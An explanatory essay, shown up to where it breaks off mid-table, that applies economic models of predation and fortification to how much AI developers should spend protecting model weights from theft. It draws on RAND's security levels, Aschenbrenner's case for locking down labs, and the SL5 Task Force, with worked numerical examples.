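# How much to spend on guarding AI model weights: economic models of predation and fortification

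## How the models describe producers, predators and guards

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The company that trains the model (the developer) spends large sums to produce them, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Developers therefore guard their weights, which uses up money, staff time and convenience that could have gone into building better models. Economists have models of this kind of trade-off, although they built them with farmland, tribes and armies in mind. In these models, a producer divides resources between making things and guarding them, while a predator divides resources between making things and taking them. Few if any published papers apply these economic models to AI companies, so the general results below come from the economics literature and the numerical examples about weights are illustrations.

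### What a thief would get

The American research organisation RAND (2024) made a detailed case for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the best of its time, fill terabytes of storage. They embody all the data, computing time and engineers' improvements to the training method that made the model expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) put the figure for frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

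A thief avoids nearly all of that expense. Besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

A rival company that steals weights gets a product that somebody else paid to develop. A state may care more that theft could wipe out a technological lead, which *AI Security Priorities* describes as potentially years long. Either thief can also strip out the safety training, and the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

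The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The lack of public cases is weak evidence about what states have done, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew of had never become public.

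Attackers differ enormously in skill and money, and RAND's five Security Levels sort defences by the attackers they can stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers sending out untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
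| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that matter most to those states |

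In 2024, RAND expected cost and effort to rise significantly with each security level. Its benchmark for SL3 includes two independent layers of security, the one for SL4 has four, and the one for SL5 has eight. At SL5 the weights are also kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is in production use. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely" stop its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them. It judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

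RAND's scale matches precautions to attackers, but RAND left open which level a given model should have. A developer who knows what SL4 requires still has to decide whether it is worth the price.

### Guarding as a use of resources

For most of the history of economics, economists took secure ownership for granted. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) quote Vilfredo Pareto's 1906 remark that people put their efforts into either producing goods or appropriating goods that others have produced. Economists then almost entirely left appropriation out of their models. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's account, appropriation differs from production in how the inputs combine. Labour and machines in a factory work together, but the inputs to a conflict work against each other, so part of what each side spends only cancels what the other side spends.

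The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first to model the choice between producing and appropriating. He did so in a few pages of his 1954 book, *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution*, in which he examined why some regions are so much richer than others, according to the University of Oslo. Unlike his research on statistical methods for economics, these pages had no discernible influence, according to *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007).

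Later authors largely reinvented his set-up. In a 1974 article on life without a state, Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer gave each person an initial holding and let people spend effort on taking from one another. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, recount that Bush had concluded that such people put too much into predation and leave both sides worse off. Usher (1987), in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, split the social cost of theft into four parts: the work the thief could have done instead, the work the victim puts into defence, the goods that perish in the act, and the deadweight loss (roughly, the worthwhile activity that people abandon because of theft). He did not count the stolen goods themselves, because they only change hands.

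Two papers from the 1990s brought the trade-off into mainstream theory. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) studied parties who choose between production and coercion. He found that, other things being equal, those with more productive resources end up with less power. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) modeled contestants who balance working their resources against fighting to gain or hold them. He found that anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay high enough for the parties to survive.

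### From spending to losses

To get numbers out of this idea, a model needs a rule that turns spending on attack and defence into a result. Economists call the rule a contest success function. The version that Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001), uses comes to

p = h / (h + θg)

Here h is fortification, the resources the defender spends only on defence, and g is attack effort, the resources the predator spends on taking the defender's output. The share of that output the defender keeps is p. The parameter θ (theta) is the relative effectiveness of attack, or how much one unit of attack effort counts against one unit of fortification. When nobody attacks, p equals 1 whatever the defender has spent.

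Suppose θ is 0.25, so the predator must spend four units to offset one unit of fortification. If each side spends 10, the defender keeps 10/(10 + 2.5), or 80%. If both sides double their spending, the defender still keeps 80%, because only the ratio matters, and the extra spending is wasted. If the defender alone raises its spending, its share rises to 89% at 20 but only to 92% at 30.

Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares the ratio form with an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two sides' spending. A defender who spends nothing loses everything to any attack, however small, under the ratio form, but still has some chance under the difference form, so the difference form makes a weaker case for a minimum level of fortification.

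p can be read as either the share of the prize that the defender keeps or the probability that the defender keeps all of it. A share makes sense for a field of grain, but probability is the more natural reading for AI weights, because a thief will usually either get a working copy or fail to. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the choice of reading makes no difference in their basic models if the parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. It does make a difference for a government that fears one disastrous theft more than a run of small losses, because that government is not risk-neutral.

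Much depends on θ, which reflects the technology of attack and defence as well as social institutions such as legal ownership or a shared respect for other people's property. Grossman assumes that θ is below 1, which gives defence the advantage. Otherwise, he argues, an owner could gain by giving its property away and then challenging the new holder for it.

θ may not be below 1 for model weights. Some experts RAND consulted thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. These states also spread the cost of their tools over many operations, so one more attack costs them much less than developing the tools did, which has the same effect in the formula as a higher θ. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions for any kind of conflict.

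Grossman calls the formula a "black box". It doesn't describe how an attack works, just as a production function doesn't explain how to make a car. For model weights, this leaves out a lot. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at them, from guessed passwords to bribed employees and armed break-ins, and warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Every additional unit of h helps in the formula, but a unit that a real company spends on firewalls does nothing about an engineer who is open to a bribe. So h has to mean money spread sensibly over all the routes, and a developer with a large but lopsided security budget has less h than its total spending.

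### Guns that do both jobs, and walls that do one

In many models of conflict, the same weapons serve for both attack and defence. In the "guns versus butter" model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, two parties divide their resources between guns and useful production, and their guns then determine who gets the combined output. With the simplest contest success function and 100 units of resources each, both parties put 50 into guns, and each can expect 50 units of output. If one party starts with 120 units and the other with 80, both still put 50 into guns and still expect 50 units of output, provided they are equally good at producing. The poorer side gives up less by arming, so it puts a larger share of its resources into guns.

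That picture suits two armies better than it suits a developer and a thief. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) separates offensive weapons, the tools of predation, from fortifications, which can only protect. Most of the measures on RAND's lists are fortifications. Limiting how many staff can access its own weights, or posting guards at its data centre, does not enable a company to take a competitor's weights. The main exception is at the top of the scale, where the benchmarks include the ability to find software flaws that nobody has yet reported. A team that can find such flaws in its own systems could exploit them in someone else's.

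Separating walls from guns lets a party become safer without becoming more dangerous to others, which is impossible when guns are the only protection. Grossman and Kim concentrate on the possibility of an equilibrium in which nobody buys weapons.

### Two equal parties who choose at the same time

Walls do not bring peace by themselves, as a model in Grossman's paper makes clear. Take two identical parties. Each has a claim to E units of some valuable resource and one unit of time, which it splits between defence (h), attack (g) and production (ℓ). Each ends up with the part of its own claim that it defends plus whatever it takes from the other. Call this total e. Consumption is then

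c = eᵃ · ℓ¹⁻ᵃ

where a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the resource matters for consumption compared with the time spent working on it.

Both parties choose all three amounts at once, and each takes the other's choices as given. A party keeps moving time from production into defence until the last minute moved saves just as much consumption as it costs. In proportional terms, the gain from a little more defence is (a/e) · E · θg/(h + θg)², where g is the other side's attack effort, and the cost is (1 − a)/ℓ. The condition for attack has the same structure. Because the parties are identical, each takes from the other exactly what it loses, so e equals E, and defence and attack turn out equal. Putting this into the condition gives

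h = g = (a/(1 − a)) · (θ/(1 + θ)²) · ℓ

and each party keeps the fraction 1/(1 + θ) of its original claim.

With a = 1/2 and θ = 0.5, each party spends about 15% of its time on defence, 15% on attack and 69% on production. Each keeps two thirds of its own claim and takes a third of the other's, so both end up holding exactly as much as they started with. But each consumes about 17% less than it would have if neither had spent time on attack or defence. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker forms of attack, with a still at 1/2.

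| θ | Defence | Attack | Production | Share of own claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.25 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Attack shrinks as θ falls, but it never reaches zero. Even when a unit of attack is worth a hundredth of a unit of defence, each party still spends about 1% of its time attacking. If neither party attacked, neither would have a reason to spend anything on defence. The smallest attack on an undefended claim takes everything, so each would then attack. Neither party would keep up a strong defence to prevent this, because each takes the other's behaviour as given. If it expected no attack, it would consider its defence a waste and drop it.

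The size of the claim, E, does not appear in the solution. Doubling the value of what the parties hold does not change how they divide their time, because the return to working rises by the same proportion as the return to fighting. This result depends on how the model treats production. In the simplest contest that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, two parties compete for a fixed prize and buy guns at a constant price, so each spends 25 when the prize is 100 and 50 when it is 200. Anyone who bases the size of the security budget on the value of the weights is assuming something like this second model, in which the cost of a unit of effort does not rise with the prize.

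If a rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while θ stays at 0.5, each party spends 32% of its time on defence, 32% on attack and only 36% on production. People fight harder over things that are useful almost as they stand. Weights are probably towards the high end of the range for a, because running a model costs so little compared with training one.

In this model both parties steal, which makes it an obviously flawed description of an AI developer. It also fits ordinary experience badly, since most property goes unchallenged most of the time. Grossman acknowledges this and sketches several fixes, including one in which the defender fortifies before the predator decides what to do.

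### A developer with 100 units

The later arguments all use a simpler example with fixed roles, so that they can be compared. A developer has 100 units of resources, which could represent a year's supply of chips, electricity and staff. It spends h units on fortification and turns the remaining 100 − h into output. The developer never attacks. The predator has its own resources and gives up one unit of production for each unit of attack effort. The relative effectiveness of attack, θ, is set at 0.25 for convenience and is not based on any measurement.

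Suppose for the moment that the predator spends 10 units on attack no matter what the developer does.

| Fortification (h) | Output | Share kept | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 66.7% | 63.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 80.0% | 72.0 |
| 13.5 | 86.5 | 84.4% | 73.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 88.9% | 71.1 |
| 40 | 60 | 94.1% | 56.5 |

The developer keeps the most output when it spends about 13.5 units on fortification, though it still loses nearly a sixth of what it makes. Beyond that point, each further unit of fortification protects less output than it displaces. Spending 10 or 20 units instead leaves the developer at most two units worse off, while spending 5 leaves it almost ten worse off. These figures assume that the predator spends 10 units however strong the fortification is, but a predator who can see the fortification before choosing has reason to behave differently.

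## The case for spending until theft no longer pays

A predator that can see how heavily a developer has fortified will usually attack less as fortification increases, and at some level it will stop attacking altogether. The developer in the example therefore has a reason to spend more on fortification than the 13.5 units that were best against an attack of fixed size. On the deterrence view, it should keep adding fortification until the predator does better by not attacking.

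### Walls first, weapons second

Grossman and Kim gave this view its best-known form in 1995. They called the outcome in which nobody buys weapons a nonaggressive equilibrium. All claims to property are then fully secure, though the parties still pay for fortifications that nobody attacks.

Grossman later explained that such an outcome is possible because each party chooses its fortification before the other chooses its attack, and cannot undo that choice. Each party must therefore consider how its fortification will change the other's behaviour, which it had no reason to do when both chose at the same time. If θ is small enough, each party will build just enough fortification to make attack unprofitable for the other.

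Irreversibility matters because, once the predator has stayed away, the defender would like to dismiss the guards and put them to productive work. If it could do so, the predator would expect it and prepare an attack. Building a data centre inside a shielded building is harder to reverse than a rule about staff access, which a manager under deadline pressure can quickly relax. Kolmar (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Property Rights and Production Inefficiencies in Tullock Contests*, asked which order of moves the parties would settle on if it were not fixed in advance.

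The other condition, a small θ, means that the defender has a large advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that Grossman and Kim's formula allowed for such an advantage, and that defenders usually, but not always, have it.

Deterrence is one of four explanations that Grossman offers for secure property. The other three are that starting an attack may carry a large fixed cost, that laws and social norms may supplement the owner's spending on protection, and that the parties may deal with each other so often that each can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Grossman doubts that these three cover every case, since property often seems secure where fixed costs are low, institutions are weak or the parties never meet again. He thinks deterrence helps explain why so many people lock their doors and so few become burglars.

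### One developer and one predator

Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Predation and production*, used fixed roles that fit a developer and a thief more closely. The prey splits its resources between production and fortification, and the predator splits its own between production and weapons. The calculation below keeps those roles but is much simpler than their published models, and its results are illustrative.

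Let the developer have N units of resources instead of 100, and let the predator see h before it chooses its attack effort, g. The predator's net gain from attacking is the share of the developer's output that it takes, less the production it gives up:

gain = (N − h) · θg/(h + θg) − g

When g is very small, the share taken is close to θg/h, so the first unit of attack effort brings in about θ(N − h)/h. Each later unit brings in less than the one before. If the first unit does not pay, no attack pays, and the predator stays at home if

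θ(N − h)/h ≤ 1

Multiplying both sides by h and collecting terms gives

h ≥ θN/(1 + θ)

Any smaller h makes at least a small attack worthwhile. A developer that wants to deter attacks therefore spends the share θ/(1 + θ) of its resources on fortification. It produces N/(1 + θ) and keeps all of it. With N = 100 and θ = 0.25, it spends 20 units and keeps 80.

That shows what deterrence costs, but the developer might still do better by spending less and putting up with some theft. To find out, suppose h is below the deterrence level. The predator then adds attack effort until the last unit only just pays for itself, which happens when

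h + θg = √(θh(N − h))

Substituting this into the formula for p shows that the developer keeps an output of √(h(N − h)/θ). The next table gives the results for θ = 0.25. Its last column subtracts the predator's attack effort from the developer's output to show what the two parties have in total after the waste. This total leaves out what the predator would have produced had it never attacked, which is the same in every row.

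| Fortification (h) | Predator's best attack (g) | Share kept | Output kept | Output minus attack effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.6 | 45.9% | 43.6 | 71.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 66.7% | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 15 | 11.4 | 84.0% | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 100% | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The developer does best by spending exactly 20 units on fortification. Just below that level, one more unit of fortification uses up a unit of output but deters enough attack to leave the developer about 1.5 units better off overall. Just above it, another unit uses up output without any benefit. If the developer had spent only 13.5 units because it believed the predator would always spend 10, it would have faced an attack of more than 14 units and kept about 68.

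The developer gains more than nine units by committing to its fortification spending before the predator chooses. If the two chose at the same time, the developer would spend about 14.6 units on fortification, the predator would spend about 12.1 on attack, and the developer would keep 70.7. When the developer moves first, the predator loses only about 2.5 units, because most of what it would have stolen would have gone to cover its spending on the attack.

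A developer will not know θ exactly, but in this range a modest error only slightly reduces what it keeps. Suppose it spends 20 units because it believes θ is 0.25. If θ is actually 0.3, the predator attacks and the developer keeps 73.0 units, when the right spending would have left it with 76.9. If θ is actually 0.2, the developer has spent more than it needed to and keeps 80 units instead of 83.3.

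The fixed cost that Grossman mentions would make deterrence cheaper. With 10 units of fortification, the predator in the table spends 20 to take 30, a net gain of 10. If it also had to spend 10 units on tools and preparation before it could begin, it would gain nothing, so 10 units of fortification would be just enough to deter it and the developer would keep 90. This helps much less against a state that already has the tools than against a criminal group that would have to build them from nothing.

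The fortification needed for deterrence rises in proportion to N, so a developer whose output doubles must also double its fortification. In *Predation and production*, Grossman and Kim quote Adam Smith's observation that an industrious and therefore wealthy nation is the most likely to be attacked. But the fortification needed does not depend on how rich the predator is, as long as the predator has enough resources for the attacks in the table, which reach about 24 units. If it has less, the developer may lose too little to justify the full cost of deterrence.

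### When attack has the advantage

The output that the developer keeps while tolerating theft, √(h(N − h)/θ), rises with h until h reaches N/2 and then falls. If θ is below 1, the deterrence level is less than N/2. Each increase in fortification up to that level raises the output kept, so the developer should spend enough to deter theft. If θ is above 1, deterrence takes more than half of the developer's resources, and the output kept starts to fall before h reaches that level. The developer then does better to stop at h = N/2, where it keeps the fraction 1/√θ of its output and loses the rest.

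| θ | Fortification needed to deter | Output kept with deterrence | Output kept with 50 units of fortification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

When θ is 4, a developer that wants to deter all theft must spend 80 of its 100 units on security, which leaves 20 for production. If it spends 50 instead, it loses half its output to theft but keeps 25. The developer can deter all theft at any value of θ, but when θ is above 1, it keeps more by spending less on security and accepting some theft.

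This limit applies to a single predator, and AI developers face more than one. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, modelled a population of potential predators and found that the guarding each producer needs for deterrence does not depend on the number of predators. In the simple example, too, a wall high enough to make the first unit of attack unprofitable for one predator makes it unprofitable for any number of equally able ones, while the losses from tolerating them grow with their number.

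Suppose several equally able predators attack at once, their efforts add up in the formula, and they divide the loot in proportion to effort. Deterrence is then the developer's best policy as long as θ is no larger than the number of predators. With θ at 4 and four predators, deterrence still leaves the developer with 20, but spending 50 on fortification now leaves it with only about 15. A developer with many capable enemies can therefore have a reason to deter them even when attack has the advantage. This result depends on the thieves having to share the output, as they would grain, which is a doubtful assumption for a file that each of them could copy.

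### Destruction, and the price of full security

Raids often destroy property as well as transfer it. Grossman notes that he and Kim showed in 1995 how to include destruction in their analysis. In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, they add that destruction makes tolerating predation less likely to be the efficient choice.

If half of what the predator takes is useless to it, each unit of attack brings in half as much. In the developer example, with θ at 0.25, this lowers the fortification needed for deterrence from 20 units to 11.1. Stolen weights could lose value in this way if the thief has too few chips to run the model widely, or if a better model comes out a few months later.

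An attack may also damage the output that the developer keeps. With θ = 4 again and half of the loot useless to the predator, deterrence now leaves the developer with 33.3 units and toleration leaves it with 35.4, so toleration is still slightly better. But if any attack also ruins half of the output the developer keeps, toleration leaves it with only 17.7 units. For an AI company, such damage would mean sabotage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that sabotage would be enough for a catastrophe, even without theft.

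More security does not necessarily bring more prosperity. Grossman and Kim described the relation between the two as complex in their 1995 paper, and the second-to-last table shows one reason. When the developer raises its fortification from 5 to 10 units, the share it keeps rises from 46% to 67%, but the two parties together have slightly less because the extra fortification uses more resources than the reduction in attack saves. Beyond 20 units, further fortification is wasted because security cannot improve any more.

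Another reason comes from the case in Grossman's model where two equal parties both produce, defend and steal. When a is 1/2, each can deter the other by spending a share θ/(1 + θ) of its time on defence. If θ is 0.25, deterrence takes 20% of their time and leaves 80% for production. When both sides choose at once and steal from each other, only 76% is left for production, so mutual deterrence makes each of them nearly 3% better off. But if θ is 0.5, deterrence takes a third of their time and leaves 67% for production, compared with 69% under mutual theft. Both parties would be completely secure but about 2% poorer. Mutual deterrence makes them better off only when θ is below about 0.41.

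This happens because theft moves goods from one party to the other, while time spent on guarding is lost. Something similar can happen over generations. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) presents a growth model in which generations that deter predators build up productive capital more slowly than earlier generations that tolerated some predation, even though deterrence can be the right choice for the later generations.

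Deterrence is therefore a private developer's best policy only if θ is below 1 or there are many predators. The condition can be stricter for society if only total output matters. People who want AI companies to adopt the strongest possible security rarely argue in those terms. They think theft would do harm far beyond the lost output.

### The argument for locking down the laboratories

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this case in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers within a few years. If a rival country stole such a system just as it became useful, he argued, it could use the system to build better ones, and the American lead would disappear. Both countries would then race, with no time to spare for safety. He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights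 would matter little by comparison.

Aschenbrenner thought the companies were badly unprepared for this. One of his examples was a man charged with stealing AI code from Google. According to the indictment, the man pasted the code into a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any leading AI company. The case suggests that an insider may need to spend little when a developer has left one route open.

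He also expected attackers to try much harder once governments understood what was at stake. AI would then become the top priority of every intelligence agency, he thought, and the agencies would "pay any cost" to get in. He pictured them using billions of dollars, thousands of staff and even special forces. He proposed defences including data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, strict vetting and monitoring of staff, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

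Aschenbrenner accepted that these measures would slow research. If they slowed a company by 10%, he argued, the company might lose ground to its competitors, but the country would be better off with 90% of its progress secured than with all of it stolen. In the developer example, giving up 10% of resources is enough for deterrence only if θ is no more than about 0.11, so that the attacker must spend at least nine units to offset one unit of defence. His comparison also leaves out intermediate cases, such as a company that gives up 5% and loses some of its secrets. The slowdown may also be greater than 10%. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* holds that security good enough to stop states would slow research a lot, including research on safety.

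He also argued for starting early, because strong security for weights would need new hardware and differently designed computing clusters, which he thought would probably take many years. A company that waited until its models were dangerous would have to choose between continuing with poor security and stopping while it caught up. He thought a gradual start would also disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later.

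The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working on this timing problem. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes the group's mission as giving American AI companies the option to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

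The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims for the option to exist by 2028 or 2029. It describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and a budget of up to $1 billion. It focuses mainly on a company close to fully automating its AI research, because the value of that company's models would then come increasingly from research they do inside the company and less from serving customers.

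Thiergart and colleagues begin with the measures that take longest, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features to their designs. They would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with physical limits on how fast data can leave. Even an intruder who defeated every other safeguard could not get the weights out through the network. The same limits would restrict the developer, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training a model across several sites might become infeasible or require very different methods. Much of the cost of fortification at this level would therefore be research that the company cannot do, which its security budget would not include.

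### Where the argument and the model part ways

Aschenbrenner and the Task Force share the model's basic picture, in which production is worth much less to a developer if someone else can take the result, attackers respond to the value of what they could take, and the defender has to build before the attack comes. The long lead times also provide some of the irreversibility the model requires, since nobody can easily turn a shielded building back into money.

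But deterrence works in the model because the predator has something better to do with its resources, so the model does not describe a predator that will spend whatever theft requires. In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, Grossman and Kim contrast the model's predator with predators in biology, which cannot switch to production when hunting goes badly. An intelligence agency with a fixed espionage budget may be closer to the biological kind. If it gives up on one company's weights, it will not switch to producing goods, although it might look for an easier target.

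Now suppose the predator values each stolen unit v times as highly as a unit of its own production. The developer must then spend the share vθ/(1 + vθ) of its resources to deter it. With θ at 0.25 and v at 4, that share is half, and above half, a developer facing only this predator is better off tolerating theft. If v is 10, deterrence takes 71% of the developer's resources and leaves it with 28.6 units, while spending 50 units and accepting theft leaves it with 31.6. As v grows, the deterrence share approaches 100%. A developer who believes that its enemies will accept any loss to steal from it therefore cannot use deterrence to justify its security budget.

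It could still try to block the attack. This seems to be what the Task Force has in mind, since the security levels rank defences by the attackers they can stop. Aschenbrenner also reports one security expert's view that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, only something like a government project could bring its chance of success below 10%. Reducing that chance would make sense even if the attack were certain to come.

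The cost of blocking an attack depends on how much the attacker will spend, whereas the cost of deterring one depends on the value of what the developer is guarding. To hold the attacker's chance of success to 10%, the developer must spend nine times θg, where g is the attacker's spending. Against an attack costing $1 billion, that is $2.25 billion when θ is 0.25 and $36 billion when θ is 4. These figures take the ratio formula literally and should not guide anyone's budget, but they show how much the answer depends on θ, which nobody has measured.

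Neither Aschenbrenner nor Thiergart and colleagues estimate that number, but some of what they write suggests that attack now has a large advantage. Both doubt that a private company can remove that advantage alone. Aschenbrenner points out that companies cannot threaten people with prison for leaking secrets, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough for SL5. In the model, government help of this kind could lower θ or add directly to the developer's own defences. If θ is 0.25 and a government supplies protection worth 10 units, the developer needs 12 units of its own to deter the predator, instead of 20.

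The Task Force's plan also differs from the model in that it commits a company only to having the option to reach SL5 within six months. This option costs less than SL5 itself, and it makes sense for a company that does not yet know when its models will need that much protection. But a predator considering an attack today faces only the defences already working, and if it learns that the company is about to switch on much stronger ones, it has a reason to attack sooner. The option would deter theft only if the company used it before the weights became worth a top-priority operation, and if potential attackers believed that it would.

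## The case for tolerating some theft while the predator is weak

In the developer example, deterrence takes 20 of the developer's 100 units whether the predator is rich or poor. That is a lot to spend against a predator that can raise only 2 units for an attack, since even a modest wall would limit the losses to a few units of output. On the toleration view, the developer should build the modest wall, accept the losses and put everything else into production. It should spend on deterrence later, if predators become strong enough to justify it.

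### A rich dynasty and a poor one

Grossman and Kim develop this idea in *Predation and Accumulation*, which presents a growth model with two dynasties, one the prey and the other a potential predator. Each generation of the prey divides its inheritance between consumption, productive capital and fortifications. Each generation of the predator does the same, with weapons in place of fortifications. Productive capital creates the wealth that a dynasty passes on. Predation moves some of the prey's wealth to the predator and destroys some of it.

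Suppose the predator dynasty starts out poor compared with the prey. It cannot afford many weapons, so the prey loses little, and its current generation chooses to tolerate the theft. But the predator's children inherit some of what their parents took. With each generation the predator becomes richer relative to the prey, the prey's property becomes less secure, and the prey builds up productive capital more slowly. Eventually the prey's property is so insecure that the generation then living does better by fortifying enough to deter the predator altogether.

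In their 1996 version, Grossman and Kim stress that security and accumulation rise together only among the generations that tolerate predation. At the switch to deterrence, security jumps while accumulation drops. A perfectly secure dynasty can therefore grow slowly even though it waited until defenses were worth their price, and an observer might wrongly think that it had overspent on them.

*Predation, Protection, and Accumulation* (Dincer and Ellis, 2005) uses a different growth model, in which people divide their labour between working for firms and taking the firms' output, and firms divide their capital between production and protection. In this model too, predation and protection both take resources away from accumulation. A producer that cares about growth therefore has to compare the two losses, and which is larger depends on how strong the predator is.

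### Where the switch comes

The developer example can show roughly where the switch happens. The calculation is an illustration and leaves out most of Grossman and Kim's growth model, including consumption, inheritance and destruction.

Let M be the most that the predator can spend on an attack. A predator with a small M has good reason to spend all of it when the developer's fortification is modest. If the developer has 6.6 units of fortification and M is 2, each unit the predator spends brings in more than three units of loot. In *Predation and production*, Grossman and Kim cite Jack Hirshleifer's example of a party with so small a share of the resources that it devotes everything it has to predation. They suggest that the Vikings and the Mongols may have come close to this at times.

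With the predator spending M, the developer keeps an output of

(N − h) · h/(h + θM)

Another unit of fortification raises the share that the developer keeps but leaves it with less output to keep a share of. The two effects balance when

h² + 2θMh = θMN

and solving this for h gives

h = −θM + √(θM(θM + N))

The same condition can be rearranged to show that the amount stolen, (N − h) · θM/(h + θM), is exactly equal to h. So a developer that tolerates theft in the best possible way loses as much to thieves as it spends on guarding against them, and the predator costs it 2h in total. Deterrence costs θN/(1 + θ), all of it spent on fortification. Toleration is therefore better as long as h is less than half the deterrence level, which works out as

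M/N < θ/(4(1 + θ))

This holds for θ up to 1. When θ is above 1, a developer facing a single predator may be better off tolerating theft no matter how rich the predator is.

With N = 100 and θ = 0.25, the developer switches from tolerating theft to deterring it when the predator can spend 5 units. The table shows the most the developer can keep if it tolerates theft. If it deters theft, it can always keep 80 units.

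| Predator's budget (M) | Best fortification if tolerating | Lost to theft | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 86.8 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 73.0 |

If the developer tolerates some theft by a predator with 2 units, it spends about 6.6 units on fortification and keeps about 86.8, nearly seven more than it would keep by deterring the predator. When the predator has 10 units, the developer ends up seven units worse off by tolerating theft than by deterring it.

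At the switching point, the developer should double its spending on fortification from 10 units to 20. The doubling does not depend on θ. Before the switch, half of what the predator costs the developer is fortification spending and half is stolen output, while after it the whole cost is fortification spending. Spending an amount in between is worse than either policy. Against a predator with 5 units, the developer keeps 80 units if it spends either 10 or 20 on fortification, but only 78.5 if it spends 15. That loss is small, but it suggests that a developer that raises its security budget by a few percent a year will spend some years at levels that make little sense.

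The position of the switching point does depend on θ.

| θ | Predator's budget at the switch, as a share of N | Fortification just before the switch | Fortification just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 25.0 | 50.0 |

When defence has a large advantage, deterring theft is cheap enough to be worth paying for even against quite poor predators. As attack becomes more effective, a developer should tolerate theft by richer predators, because the cost of stopping them rises faster than the losses they cause.

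### What toleration does over time

The example also shows why a producer that deters theft accumulates more slowly. At the switching point, the developer is equally well off under either policy because it keeps 80 units. It produces 90 units and loses ten to thieves if it tolerates theft, but produces only 80 if it deters theft, because ten units that were used in production now go to fortification.

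If the predator's gains also count, toleration remains better up to a larger predator budget. At the developer's switching point, a budget of 5 units, output minus attack effort is 85 units under toleration and 80 under deterrence. Deterrence gives the higher total only when the budget is above about 7.8 units. Between 5 and 7.8, a self-interested developer will choose deterrence even though it leaves the two parties with less in total.

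To see how the developer moves from one policy to the other, suppose the predator starts with 0.5 units and puts 60% of what it steals into its next attack. The developer has 100 units in every round. For an AI company, a round could be one generation of models.

| Round | Predator's budget | Fortification | Output | Share kept | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 96.6 | 96.5% | 93.2 |
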